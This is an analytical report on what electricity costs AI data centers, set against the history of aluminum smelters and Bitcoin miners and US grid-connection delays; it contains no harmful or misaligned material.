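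"Operating cost" here means what the owner spends to keep a finished data center running. In Epoch AI's model, this is about $900 million a year for electricity, taxes, maintenance, labor and water. Electricity accounts for 66 percent of it, in the middle of the Chinese range. When the yearly charge for the chips and buildings is included, electricity accounts for 7 percent of the total.

Peng Li, chief technology officer of the Chinese chip company MetaX, made this correction on state television in June 2026. According to 新浪财经's *AI热潮背后的经济账业内人士拆解AI算力真实成本* (2026), Peng said the 60 to 70 percent refers to running costs, not the cost over a data center's whole life. For a center with 10,000 AI chips and an investment of about 1.5 billion yuan, he put electricity and maintenance together at no more than 20 percent. The same two items come to 8 percent in Epoch AI's model. Cheaper hardware could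 explain much of the gap, since Peng's example works out to about $22,000 per chip, half IFP's estimate for an American site with Nvidia's H100.

Electricity is a large cost for companies in the business that don't buy chips. The solar developer Jinko Power plans a computing center with 1 GW of equipment in the western city of Zhongwei for 24.5 billion yuan ($3.6 billion), according to Yicai's *China's Jinko Power Surges After Revealing USD3.6 Billion Green Computing Center Plan* (2026). That is a tenth of Epoch AI's figure for construction cost, so the budget probably covers the building and power equipment, while tenants bring the servers. Using Epoch AI's factor for converting building costs to annual costs, $3.6 billion is about $470 million a year. Electricity at 0.35 yuan (5 cents) per kWh, a typical price in the cheaper parts of China, would add about $370 million a year.

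Electricity can't explain much of the 36-fold price difference between DeepSeek and comparable AI models. Tian and Jiang, who suggest that cheap power is one reason Chinese models sell well abroad, note that DeepSeek charges about $0.42 per million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), while comparable models cost roughly $15. If electricity is 7 percent of the cost of computing, free power would let a company cut its prices by only 7 percent.

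Even at 7 percent of the cost, electricity can still affect where a company builds. The company pays roughly the same for chips everywhere, so the cost differences between two sites come from power prices, taxes, construction and waiting time. Chen Yangyuan's report for the Chinese business news service Yicai gives this as a reason why companies have built so many data centers in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia. But because electricity is a small share of the cost, a fairly small advantage of another kind, such as an earlier grid connection, can outweigh a difference in power prices.

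### Testing Alibaba's estimate

*The AI+ energy action plan*, from chinapolicy, reports a much larger estimate of the savings by Wang Chaoyang, who manages Alibaba Cloud's data centers worldwide. Wang estimates that electricity for a 1 GW data center costs some 5 billion yuan (about $740 million) less each year in a low-price region than on the developed coast. That saving is larger than the whole electricity bill in Epoch AI's model.

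Wang's own prices don't support the estimated saving of 5 billion yuan. In 马's (2026) interview, *对话阿里云全球数据中心总经理王朝阳*, Wang said that electricity costs about 0.35 yuan per kWh in some places and nearly 0.7 yuan in others. At Epoch AI's utilization, the site would use 7.1 billion kWh a year, so a difference of 0.35 yuan per kWh would save 2.5 billion yuan, half the estimate. Saving 5 billion at that utilization would require free electricity in the cheaper region. Even if the site ran at full power all year, the saving would be only 3.5 billion yuan.

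The most likely explanation is that Wang had a bigger site in mind. In *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub*, Chen quotes Wang as giving the same saving of 5 billion yuan for data centers "of the same scale", but doesn't specify the scale. At Wang's prices, a site with 2 GW of equipment would save almost exactly that amount.

虎嗅's *当乌兰察布遇见DeepSeek* (2026), a Huxiu article about DeepSeek's plans in Ulanqab, assumes that a 1 GW site uses about 7 billion kWh a year. It puts the price of electricity at 0.35 yuan per kWh in Ulanqab and more than 0.6 yuan in eastern China. At those prices, a site in Ulanqab would save at least 1.75 billion yuan a year compared with one in eastern China.

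Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that a data center in Ulanqab with 221 MW of computing equipment, probably Huawei chips, cost $8.4 billion. That is $38 billion per gigawatt, the same as in the American model. If other costs are also similar, moving a 1 GW site from the coast to Ulanqab lowers its total cost by about 4 percent at Wang's prices. Wang's 5 billion yuan would be just under 9 percent of the total cost.

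Local governments can lower the price further, but the extra savings are small. In western Inner Mongolia, wind and solar farms can supply a data center through their own line, which avoids the public grid's charges. This can cut the price from 0.35 to 0.28 yuan per kilowatt-hour, which Huxiu calculates would save a 1 GW site nearly 500 million yuan a year. That is about $74 million, or less than 1 percent of the total cost. Wang told Ma that direct supply doesn't always pay where grid power is already cheap. Liu Zhi, an energy researcher at Tsinghua University cited by chinapolicy, says the teams running big companies' data centers see no reason to risk interruptions for electricity savings that are tiny compared with revenue.

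### Changing the assumptions

Epoch AI's inputs are uncertain, and some could be wrong by a lot. The table below shows the effect of changing one input at a time while holding the rest of the model fixed.

| Change to the model | Electricity per year | Total per year | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.59 billion | $8.5 billion | 7% |
| Power at 3 cents per kWh | $0.21 billion | $8.1 billion | 3% |
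| Power at 20 cents per kWh | $1.42 billion | $9.3 billion | 15% |
| On-site power at twice the grid price | $1.18 billion | $9.1 billion | 13% |
| Utilization of 90% | $0.75 billion | $8.7 billion | 9% |
| Servers and network at half price | $0.59 billion | $5.4 billion | 11% |
| Servers and network last 3 years | $0.59 billion | $13 billion | 5% |
| Servers and network last 7 years | $0.59 billion | $7 billion | 8% |
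| Construction and chips cost $50 billion | $0.59 billion | $10.9 billion | 5% |

Raising the electricity price from 3 cents, which Zheng reported for Chinese data centers, to 20 cents, about what an average business pays in Japan, increases the total cost of the site by 15 percent. The working life of the chips matters far more, since a site that replaces them every three years costs nearly twice as much as one that keeps them for seven. The $50 billion in the last row is Nvidia's Jensen Huang's 2025 figure for a gigawatt of AI computing, according to 智东西's *让Token像土豆一样便宜，要闯哪四关？* (2026).

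Zhao Yizu, whose company trains AI models in Qinghai, in western China, told National Business Daily in July 2026 that the location cuts the yearly power bill by about 30 percent and that the cool climate makes equipment last about 20 percent longer. In Epoch AI's model, the cheaper power would save around $180 million a year and the longer equipment life $700 million to $900 million. The second saving is doubtful, because owners may replace working chips when better ones come out. But if Zhao is even half right about equipment life, the cool climate would save more than the cheaper electricity.

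Higher utilization raises the electricity bill but makes computing cheaper. At 90 percent utilization instead of 71, the site uses more power but spreads its fixed costs over more work, so each unit of computing costs about 20 percent less. 虎嗅's *全国500座智算中心* (2026) cites an estimate by a research institute of the server maker Inspur that China's AI computing centers use only about 30 percent of their capacity on average. If power use fell in proportion to utilization, a center like Epoch AI's that ran at 30 percent with free electricity would still pay twice as much per unit of computing as one that ran at 71 percent and paid 20 cents per kWh.

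On-site power plants are harder to account for. Epoch AI left them out, but expects that they would raise the cost of the facility and might change the cost of energy. To represent them, the table simply doubles the price of power, which adds 7 percent to the total. An owner who builds the plants would pay part of that as a capital cost instead. If the factor for buildings is applied to generating equipment, every $1 billion of it adds about $130 million a year, before fuel.

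### When electricity would become a large share

Under Epoch AI's other assumptions, electricity would make up a quarter of the total cost at about 37 cents per kWh and half at about $1.12. The average British business pays 44.5 cents, which would put electricity at 29 percent of the total, though a site this large should pay less. No country with ordinary industrial prices is close to the price at which electricity would be the main cost of a new AI data center.

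Cheaper chips would raise electricity's share of the cost. But even if Nvidia gave away the servers and network equipment, electricity at 8.34 cents would be only about 26 percent of the remaining cost, because the buildings are expensive too. With hardware at half price, 90 percent utilization and power at 20 cents, the share would be 27 percent. Xie's claim that electricity is the largest part of the cost of AI services therefore doesn't hold for new data centers, even if competition makes chips much cheaper.

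Electricity prices can matter more for old chips than for new ones. Once a company has paid for its chips, it can't get the money back by turning them off, so it will keep them running as long as they earn more than their running costs. Two-thirds of those costs are electricity. Cheap power could therefore keep older chips in service for longer, and a country with a lot of it might have more computing capacity than its purchases of new chips suggest. This would probably help inference more than frontier training, for which companies prefer the newest chips.

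Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from figures that companies keep private. Epoch AI had to use average power prices and outside estimates of server costs, and it found that many tax-break agreements were incomplete or hard to compare. OpenAI's electricity use is also hard to estimate from its accounts. Crooked Timber's *AI Electricity use* (2026) estimated it from the roughly $8 billion the company spent on serving its customers, but had to assume that a quarter of this was electricity. At 10 cents per kWh, that share would buy 20 TWh, while Epoch AI's 7 percent would buy less than 6 TWh.

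A few large operators could settle the question by publishing four figures for one site: its metered electricity use, the price in the power contract, the purchase price of the chips and the date they stopped using them. Wang's estimate would require only the size of the site and the two prices.

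## How power prices moved aluminum smelters and Bitcoin miners

Aluminum smelters and Bitcoin miners have both moved from country to country in search of cheap electricity. AI companies have much less reason to do so, because electricity accounts for about 40 percent of the cost of making aluminum but 7 percent of the yearly cost of the AI data center that Epoch AI modeled. Smelter owners also signed power contracts lasting decades, collected subsidies and left power lines behind when their smelters closed, and this part of their history may be more relevant to AI data centers.

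### Aluminum follows cheap power

A smelter makes aluminum by passing a strong electric current through alumina, a white powder refined from bauxite ore, dissolved in molten salt. Each tonne of aluminum takes 13 to 16 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity, according to *Strategic Loads*, a report for the American energy security group SAFE (Seo, 2026). That is more than an average American household uses in a year, and people in the industry call aluminum "solid electricity". Alumina is easy to ship, so companies can build smelters wherever power is cheap.

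Japan's smelters could make 1.5 million tonnes a year at their peak, but they depended on electricity from oil. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, the country chose to shut them and invest in smelters in Australia, Venezuela and Africa (Hotter, 2022, *Why history provides a cautionary tale for aluminium*). Japanese capacity fell to less than 10,000 tonnes, according to the Shanghai metals data company SMM (2025). Japan's carmakers and builders kept operating with imported metal.

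The American Northwest lost its smelters more slowly. The Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), a federal agency that sells electricity from dams on the Columbia River, signed its first smelter contract in 1939. Its first administrator, J.D. Ross, had not wanted smelters because they used a lot of power and employed few people, but Congress was complaining about low revenue. The region eventually had ten smelters, with 40 percent of American smelting capacity. At full operation they drew 3,150 MW on average and employed about 11,000 people, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional planning body.

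The low price lasted about 40 years. BPA and many of its customers then helped build five nuclear plants, costs rose, and BPA raised its rates by nearly 250 percent between 1979 and 1983. Later in the 1980s it tied the smelters' rate to the world price of aluminum so that they would not cut production whenever that price fell. The companies gave up some of their long-term contracts in 1996 and 1997 because wholesale power was cheaper. Then a shortage on the West Coast in 2000 and 2001 drove wholesale prices up by a factor of 10 to 20 or more. By the summer of 2001, all ten smelters had stopped or were barely running. A few restarted, and the last of them, Alcoa's Intalco plant at Ferndale, Washington, ran until about 2020.

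Expensive power wasn't the only cause. The plants were old, and the Council also mentions labor costs and newer smelters abroad. BPA (2024) attributes the closures mostly to global competition. In 1992, the industrial customers that BPA served directly, including paper and chemical companies, provided a quarter of its revenue. Of these customers, only one paper mill is left. BPA could sell the dams' power to local utilities with growing populations instead.

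North America made 42 percent of the world's aluminum in 1973 and less than 6 percent in 2021, according to industry figures that Hotter cites. Much of the new capacity went to places with more energy than they could easily sell. Iceland has far more hydroelectric and geothermal power than its people need, and no cable to export it. The Gulf states had cheap natural gas.

China built by far the most smelting capacity. Its aluminum output rose from 12.6 million tonnes in 2007 to almost 45 million in 2025, according to ING's *Aluminium deficit will support prices in 2026* (2025). Cheap coal helped, but Dick Evans, a former head of the Canadian producer Alcan, told Hotter that local governments owned many of the smelters and power plants and kept them producing even when it made no economic sense.

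### Counting the subsidies

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, tried to work out how much governments had helped. The OECD's *Measuring distortions in international markets* (2019) covers 17 companies that together own more than half of the world's smelting capacity. For energy, it uses the price-gap method:

subsidy = (benchmark price − price paid) × amount bought

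The benchmark is what the company would have paid without government help, and choosing it is the hard part. In Québec, the OECD used the average price for other large industrial customers and found that some smelters paid 1 to 2 cents less per kWh. In Saudi Arabia, it compared the official tariff with Dubai's, which reportedly covers the cost of supply, and found a gap of 5 to 6 cents. Bahrain neither imported nor exported gas at the time, so the OECD used an estimate of what imported gas would cost.

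The OECD compared the interest each company paid on its loans with what a private lender might have charged. The difference depends heavily on the assumptions, so the OECD calculated it in three steps, each adding to the one before.

| Support to 17 aluminum companies, 2013–2017 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Cheap energy and other inputs | 9.2 |
| Grants, tax breaks and similar help | 3.5 |
| Cheap loans, lowest estimate | 7.5 |
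| Added by pricing in the risks of lending in local currency | 32.2 |
| Added by removing the benefit of state guarantees | 15.8 |
| Total | 68.2 |

The total is about $20 billion with the lowest estimate for loans and $68 billion with the highest. Chinese companies received over 90 percent of the $68 billion, but half of the $68 billion is cheap finance for SPIC alone. SPIC is one of China's five big state-owned power companies and does much more than make aluminum. The $20 billion is the safer estimate, and the OECD considered even that a lower bound because it excludes cheap land and water.

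Cheap energy and other inputs make up nearly half of the lower total. Some of this is alumina and electricity that a local state-owned company sold below the market price to China Hongqiao, the world's largest aluminum producer. Later OECD work on 32 aluminum companies valued below-market borrowing in China at 4 to 7 percent of the companies' yearly revenue, according to the Aluminum Association, which represents American producers.

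Bahrain's smelter, Alba, is a clearer case of cheap energy. It uses more electricity than the rest of the country and received $2.5 billion of energy support over the five years. At its capacity of 970,000 tonnes a year, the support comes to about $520 per tonne, or 3.6 cents per kWh if a tonne takes 14.5 MWh. The same discount would lower the yearly cost of Epoch AI's gigawatt site by 3 percent.

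### What became of the overcapacity

The OECD concluded that government support explained some of the growth in capacity. Aluminum prices fell between 2011 and 2015, and companies closed smelters in Europe and North America while most producers in China and the Gulf stayed solidly profitable.

China's government eventually stopped the boom. In 2017 it capped capacity at 45 million tonnes, and by the end of that year it had halted 11.6 million tonnes that broke the rules, according to Reuters (2026). Anyone who wants to build a new smelter in China now has to close an old one of the same size. Demand caught up, and by December 2025 ING was forecasting a shortage. Then war broke out in Iran, and Iranian forces bombed smelters in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, according to a Bloomberg story retold by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *美国铝厂关闭后改挖比特币建数据中心* (2026). The market faced its biggest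 supply shock in 50 years, according to Mining Weekly's *China's aluminium output surge tests capacity and demand limits*.

The glut is gone, but the smelters haven't returned to the countries that lost them. China now makes 63 percent of the world's aluminum, and its companies are building smelters in Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Angola because they can't expand at home. European capacity fell from 4.8 million tonnes in 2008 to 2.9 million in 2025, according to AlCircle's *How is electricity reshaping the future of aluminium smelters*. After power prices soared in 2021 and 2022, European producers kept cutting output even when prices fell, according to Argus Media's *Europe Al cuts continue despite power relief*.

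### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin miners run specialized computers that compete to guess a number, and the winner of each round receives new bitcoins. The network makes the guessing harder as more machines join, so miners together use more electricity to earn the same total reward. When the reward no longer covers the power bill, the miners with the most expensive power switch off first.

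Bitcoin miners can move easily because their machines are small and a mine needs little besides power and an internet connection. Before China banned mining, miners there moved to Sichuan each rainy season, when the province's dams had spare power. A chart from Cambridge Judge Business School, which tracks where mining takes place, clearly shows this migration.

China banned Bitcoin mining in June 2021. The global hashrate, the number of guesses all miners make per second, fell 38 percent that month. The table below shows each country's share of the hashrate. The data come from Cambridge Judge Business School's *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus* (first two columns), *Geographic shift* (third column) and *Bitcoin mining electricity update new data* (last column).

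| Country | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | near zero | 21.1% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |

These shares are rough estimates because they come from a few mining pools, groups of miners who share their rewards, with only 32 to 38 percent of the world's hashrate, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. Covert mining brought China's share back to 21 percent, and some of those miners may have been running all along while hiding their location.

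China's share was already falling before the ban, but the ban moved more mining in a few weeks than everything else had in the previous year and a half. The price of power had more influence on where the miners went next. Kazakhstan borders China and had cheap electricity from coal, so its share more than doubled in four months. But it didn't have enough electricity for the miners and ran short that autumn and winter. The grid operator rationed their power, then cut them off in January 2022. The government also put a special tax on the electricity they used.

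### What a megawatt-hour is worth

| | Aluminum smelter | Bitcoin mine | AI data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity's share of cost | About 40% | Usually the largest running cost | About 7% |
| Life of the equipment | Decades | A few years | About five years for chips, longer for buildings |
| Ease of moving | Very hard | Easy | Hard, though a company can move the chips |
| Value per MWh | $183–$226 of metal | Varies with the bitcoin price | At least $1,200 to break even |

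The aluminum figures in the last row use a December 2025 price of $2,932 per tonne, from AlCircle's *45Mt cap in name only*. The AI figure is the cost of Epoch AI's modeled site per MWh of electricity it uses, which its owner has to earn back. The site uses 7.1 million MWh a year. A smelter could use that electricity to make about 490,000 tonnes of aluminum, worth $1.4 billion, while the computing costs $8.5 billion.

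This compares the selling price of aluminum with the cost of an AI site, and an AI company might sell its computing at a loss for years. Aluminum has also become more expensive since the war began. But even if the metal sold for twice as much, the AI site would still cost about three times as much per MWh as the aluminum was worth.

A company that gets more value from each MWh can pay more for it. American industry paid an average of $81 per MWh in 2024. Seo estimates that a new American smelter needs power at about $40 for decades, while data centers have kept running at about $115. The $75 difference would add about $1,090 to the cost of a tonne of aluminum, or 37 percent of the December price, and about 6 percent to the cost of the AI site. Data center owners could probably pay more than $115, since that is only what some have paid so far.

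A Bitcoin miner's revenue per MWh rises with the price of bitcoin and falls as more machines join the network. Several large miners have started converting their sites to AI computing, which suggests that AI pays better.

### Data centers on old smelter sites

One of these miners, TeraWulf, bought the idle aluminum smelter at Hawesville, Kentucky, for $200 million in February 2026. Century Aluminum had shut it in 2022, citing high power costs. Seo notes that it was the last American smelter able to make high-purity aluminum for defense. In July Anthropic signed a 20-year, $19 billion lease there for 401 MW of computing capacity, according to Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test*. The first part should open by late 2027. Skibell (2026) reports in *Bitcoin miner bets on AI with $19B deal in Kentucky* that some local people oppose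 the project.

The rent is $950 million a year. A smelter that drew 401 MW all year would make about 240,000 tonnes of aluminum, worth $710 million at the December 2025 price. Anthropic, which must also buy the chips, will therefore pay more in rent than the smelter could earn from selling all its metal.

Those chips and the rest of the computing equipment will cost Anthropic about $10 billion, according to the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *TeraWulf Energy Plan Attachments*. Spread over the equipment's working life, as in Epoch AI's model, that is $2.4 billion a year. If the site uses power at the rate the model assumes, the actual contract rent and the equipment together come to about $1,180 per MWh before electricity, close to the model's estimate of about $1,120.

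Alcoa's Massena East smelter in New York closed in 2014, and Bitcoin miners moved into part of it in 2018. NYDIG, a company that began in Bitcoin mining, wants to build a data center of up to 635 MW there. The existing equipment can supply 435 MW of that. In October 2026 Alcoa agreed to sell part of the site for up to $315 million to a data center company, which it did not name. Alcoa has been trying to sell ten former American smelter sites, according to Bloomberg's *Alcoa Is Close to a Deal to Sell Smelter Site to Bitcoin Miner* (2026).

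The Massena project may be delayed. In July 2026, New York's governor paused permits for data centers of 50 MW or more, according to *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center* (Misdary, 2026). *No Gas, All Hydro, Still Banned* (2026), an article on the gas industry news site Marcellus Drilling News, reports that the pause froze the project.

Neither smelter closed because of AI. Hawesville had been idle for more than three years when TeraWulf bought it, and Massena East for more than a decade when Alcoa agreed to sell. The data centers take away the chance of a restart, and perhaps the power for new smelters. Seo argues that smelters and data centers now compete for the same grid connections and that the smelters are losing. SAFE wants Congress to help pay smelters' power bills, so it has a reason to stress the conflict.

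Some companies still think they can make aluminum in the United States. Century and Emirates Global Aluminium plan to build a 750,000-tonne smelter in Inola, Oklahoma, according to Century Aluminum's *Hawesville to be redeveloped into high tech campus*. It would need about 1.2 GW around the clock, as much as a very large AI data center. Tariffs on imported aluminum help the project but don't lower the price of power.

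### Which lessons carry over to AI

Cheap power is unlikely to attract AI companies the way it attracted smelters, because electricity is a small part of an AI company's costs. Old chips that are already paid for may be an exception, since they resemble Bitcoin machines more than new chips do.

Long contracts matter for AI, though more for the supply of power than for its price. Smelters have often closed when a contract ran out. Rio Tinto's Tomago smelter in Australia may be next, because its contract ends in 2028 and the company expects to pay far more from 2029, according to S&P Global's *Nothing should be left on table to keep Rio Tinto's aluminum smelter*. The Mozal smelter in Mozambique could not secure a reliable power supply, and its owner has mothballed it, according to *South32 to sell most of its aluminium assets to Alcoa Corporation* (de Bruyn, 2026). An AI company could absorb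 a price increase like Tomago's, but its chips, like Mozal's machinery, would be useless without power.

Utilities need long contracts too, because a plant can close long before its power lines wear out. When Alcoa idled its smelter at Wenatchee, Washington, it owed the local utility $67 million under its contract unless the smelter restarted by June 2017. A month before the deadline, the utility agreed to accept $7.3 million and give Alcoa more time. Even a clear penalty may therefore shrink when a big customer asks to renegotiate. At Hawesville, the utility has lost about $40 million in transmission revenue, and it was lucky that someone else wanted the lines. Utilities that serve AI data centers may not find such an eager replacement if demand for computing collapses and every data center owner is trying to sell.

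Subsidies for a plant also tend to outlast the reasons for starting them. Australia's federal government and the state of Victoria put up 240 million Australian dollars to keep Alcoa's Portland smelter open, and the country's energy minister has said that "nothing should be left on the table" to save the Tomago smelter. Governments support smelters largely to protect jobs, and AI data centers employ few people. TeraWulf expects about 95 permanent employees at Hawesville, plus an unknown number from Anthropic, while smelters in the Northwest employed around 1,400 people for every 400 MW. But SAFE now defends smelters mainly on national security grounds, and AI companies can make the same argument without employing many people.

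The OECD pointed out that companies with subsidized new equipment may later be able to compete without help. This is less likely with AI chips because they need replacing much sooner. A smelter can run for more than 40 years, but a government that paid for a data center's chips would have to pay again in about five years to keep the data center up to date.

Cheap loans could do more for AI than cheap power. If a state bank cut the cost of capital by three percentage points, the owner of Epoch AI's site would save about $500 million a year on servers and network equipment alone. Halving the price of electricity would save about $300 million.

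## Does price or speed of connection decide where US data centers go?

For most large AI data centers in the United States, getting power a year earlier is worth more than getting it cheaply. A finished 1 GW site costs its owner about $22 million a day before it uses any electricity, and waits for a grid connection differ by years between regions. Electricity prices matter mainly when two sites could open at about the same time.

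### How a large site connects to the grid

The developer first applies to the local utility for a certain number of megawatts by certain dates, pays a deposit and usually has to show that it controls the land. In much of the country, a regional grid operator runs the high-voltage network that several utilities share. The largest is PJM, whose territory stretches from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina. PJM (2026) relies on utilities to report the new demand they expect, and once a year it reviews how likely those projects are to go ahead. It doesn't keep a queue for large customers.

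Engineers then add the site to a computer model of the grid and simulate the hours of highest demand. If the extra load would overload a line or transformer, they design an upgrade and estimate its cost. The developer can withdraw at that point. Otherwise it signs an agreement, puts up financial security and waits while the utility orders equipment and builds. Most large sites then increase their power use in stages.

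A developer that withdraws can delay everyone behind it in the queue. As Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) explains, engineers assume that earlier projects will go ahead with their upgrades, so if one drops out, they may have to redo their studies of later projects. Many applicants drop out, because applying costs little and some developers ask for power in several places at once. By October 2025, data centers had asked ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, for 143.5 GW of connections, compared with the 85.9 GW of demand it had served at its highest peak.

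| Stage | How long it takes |
|---|---|
| Studying the site's effect on the grid | About 9 months at some grid operators, 2 years in PJM |
| Getting new transformers | 2 to 3 years |
| Building a new transmission line, if the site needs one | More than 10 years on average |
| Connecting new power plants, if the region is short of supply | 55 months (median in 2023) |
| Whole process in the slowest regions | Up to 7 years |

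The nine-month figure comes from *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*, a summary of recent federal orders by the law firm White & Case. The seven-year figure comes from *Large Load Reform*, an analysis by Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Some stages overlap, but most of a long wait is for equipment and construction. A utility can finish its studies sooner by hiring more engineers, but a transformer factory with a full order book can't speed up for one customer.

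Good figures for how long data centers wait for a grid connection are scarce, and people sometimes use figures for power plants instead. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* gives a wait of over 55 months for connection requests above 200 MW. This is so close to the median for power plants that it may be a power plant figure.

### What a delay costs

In Epoch AI's cost model of a 1 GW site, electricity costs $594 million a year and everything else costs $7.9 billion, or about $660 million a month. If the finished site has no power for a month, the owner loses more than a year of electricity would cost.

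The owner can reduce this loss by sending the servers and network equipment, which account for $6.2 billion of the $7.9 billion, to another site with spare room. The empty building and its cooling equipment would still cost about $120 million a month, so five months of delay would cost as much as a year of electricity. But a company's other sites may be waiting for power too. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it didn't have enough finished buildings close to power.

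A delay happens once, though, while a company pays for electricity every year. Suppose a second site opens later than the first but offers power for two cents less per kWh, which saves about $142 million a year.

| | All equipment stands idle | Chips run elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a one-month delay | $660 million | $120 million |
| Cost of a one-year delay | $7.9 billion | $1.4 billion |
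| Years of cheaper power needed to repay a one-year delay | 56 | 10 |

If the chips can run elsewhere, the savings from cheaper power make up for a three-month delay in about two and a half years, so the site that connects later may be the better choice. Making up for a one-year delay takes ten years, and by then the owner has probably replaced the chips twice.

These figures assume the delay is unexpected. A developer who knows the connection will come late can build and order chips later, so that little equipment sits idle. But it still loses the income or research the computing would have produced. That loss may be large for a company racing its competitors, but it is hard to estimate.

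### Where the largest campuses went

The most informative sites are those where developers had to choose between early power and cheap power. When xAI opened its Memphis data center in 2024, the site could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid. According to Works in Progress, xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines instead of waiting for a bigger connection. Industrial electricity in Tennessee is cheaper than the American average, and turbine power usually costs more per kWh than grid power, so xAI accepted a higher price to start sooner. It planned to switch to grid power when the utility finished its upgrades. Epoch AI reports that Meta also ran the first stage of its Orion site on hundreds of megawatts of off-grid power.

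Anthropic's lease at the old smelter site in Hawesville, Kentucky, is further evidence that speed of connection matters more than price. The site's electricity was too expensive for making aluminum but acceptable for AI because the high-voltage lines were already there.

Abilene, Texas, the first site of OpenAI's Stargate project, is weaker evidence because Texas offers both advantages. Its industrial power is cheap, and ERCOT connects new power plants faster than any other American grid operator. ERCOT lets a plant start before the utility finishes upgrading the network, as long as the plant turns off when the lines are full. Even so, Crusoe, the company building the Abilene campus, planned to generate power on site until the grid could take over.

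Data centers in general don't always go where connections are quick. PJM expects to host as much as 70 percent of future American data centers, according to White & Case, although its queue for new power plants is the slowest in the country. Ordinary data centers have reasons, such as fiber and customers, to stay near existing clusters. Some of the projects behind PJM's forecast may also never open.

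A handful of campuses can't show whether price or speed of connection decides where companies train frontier models, because each company also weighed taxes, land and local politics. The prices and connection dates that utilities offered at the sites each company turned down would be stronger evidence, but companies rarely publish them.

### Generating power on site

If power from on-site turbines costs twice as much as grid power, the owner of the modeled site pays an extra $594 million a year. The owner recovers one year's extra cost if the turbines bring the site into operation 27 days sooner. If the chips could have run elsewhere, the site has to start five months sooner to recover that cost. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that turbines save a year or more.

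Developers have responded by planning to generate their own power on a large scale. The research firm Halcyon counted 28 GW of gas plants under development to supply data centers directly, and SemiAnalysis forecast that developers would build more than 40 GW of data centers that run on their own power (both cited by Majkut and colleagues). Anthropic expected all American AI to need at least 50 GW in 2028, so these plants could supply a large part of that. But many may never open, and others will connect to the grid later.

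Size is one obstacle to powering a data center off-grid. The modeled site can draw up to 1.14 GW, including cooling, so it would need 1.5 to 1.9 GW of turbines under the IEA's rule that reliable on-site supply requires 30 to 70 percent spare capacity. A plant that big needs a major gas pipeline. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid generation. By July 2026, the largest off-grid projects faced local opposition and doubts about their reliability, according to Axios' *Future of Energy* (2026).

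Solar panels with batteries avoid both the pipeline and the wait for turbines, but they need a lot of land. The modeled site uses 0.81 GW on average. In a sunny place, panels average about a quarter of their maximum output over day and night, so the site would need about 3.3 GW of panels, covering roughly 80 square kilometers. It would also need about 11 GWh of batteries to run for 14 hours without sun.

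If the panels cost $1 billion per gigawatt and the batteries $200 million per gigawatt-hour, both rough assumptions, the system would cost about $5.5 billion. Annualized at the rate Epoch AI uses for buildings, that is around $720 million a year. This is 20 percent more than the grid bill, but it would raise the site's total annual cost by only 1.5 percent. The estimate leaves out energy losses and cloudy weeks, which would require more panels and batteries or some backup gas turbines.

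### Cutting demand at peak hours

A developer can also offer to use less power when the grid is under strain. Researchers at Duke University led by Tyler Norris estimated in 2025 that existing American power plants could supply 76 GW of new demand if the new customers cut their annual use by the equivalent of 22 hours at full power. At 44 hours, or half a percent of the year, the estimate rises to about 100 GW.

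Accepting interruptions in exchange for a faster connection is a good trade for an AI company. Interruptions would lose the modeled site half a percent of its yearly cost, or $43 million a year, while connecting one month sooner would gain it as much as it would lose to interruptions in 15 years. Batteries or backup generators would reduce the loss by keeping the chips running. Contracts that penalize interruptions are an obstacle for sites that serve customers, but a company training its own model can pause the run and continue from a saved copy.

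The Duke estimate compares demand with the output of power plants across whole regions, but it doesn't account for whether local lines could carry the power to a particular site.

Data centers can disconnect from the grid quickly because most have their own generators. On July 22, 2026, a routine network fault caused data centers using nearly 3.9 GW to switch to their generators without warning, according to PJM. It was the largest such event in PJM's history and disturbed voltages and frequency far beyond the area. If operators could schedule a switch of that size for a hot afternoon, it would free as much power as several large plants produce. PJM now wants data centers to stay connected through ordinary faults.

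### Splitting a training run across sites

Spreading training across several sites would let a company use small amounts of spare power at each instead of finding gigawatts at one. Epoch AI considered a 10 GW training run split among 23 existing gas plants between Illinois and Georgia, each with 300 to 800 MW to spare. A data center beside each plant would hold a complete copy of the model.

Training proceeds in steps. In each step the chips process a batch of text and calculate small corrections to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In Epoch AI's example, the sites divide each batch among themselves, combine their corrections over fiber cables and update all 23 copies in the same way before starting the next batch. The exchange adds some time to every step:

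time per exchange = cable length × 5 microseconds per km + amount of data ÷ network capacity

A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 km of cable. Sending the corrections for a model with 72 trillion parameters takes about another 190 milliseconds at 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a modern transatlantic cable. The total delay is about 220 milliseconds per batch, compared with 4.8 seconds to process the batch. A run that would take 100 days at a single site would therefore take at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

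Companies have split training across sites only on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings. Nvidia used two data centers 1,000 km apart to train a model with 340 billion parameters, about 1/200 the size of the one in the example. Using more sites also means more equipment that can fail and more permits to obtain, so Epoch AI expects companies to combine sites mainly for training runs that need more than 10 GW.

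Splitting a run eases a local shortage but adds nothing to the national supply. Rock Springs in Maryland, the plant with the most spare capacity in the example, produces only 2 percent of what it could in a year because it runs only when demand peaks. Nearby customers need its power in those hours, so a data center next to it would then have to reduce its demand or use its own generators.

### Will power stop the buildout?

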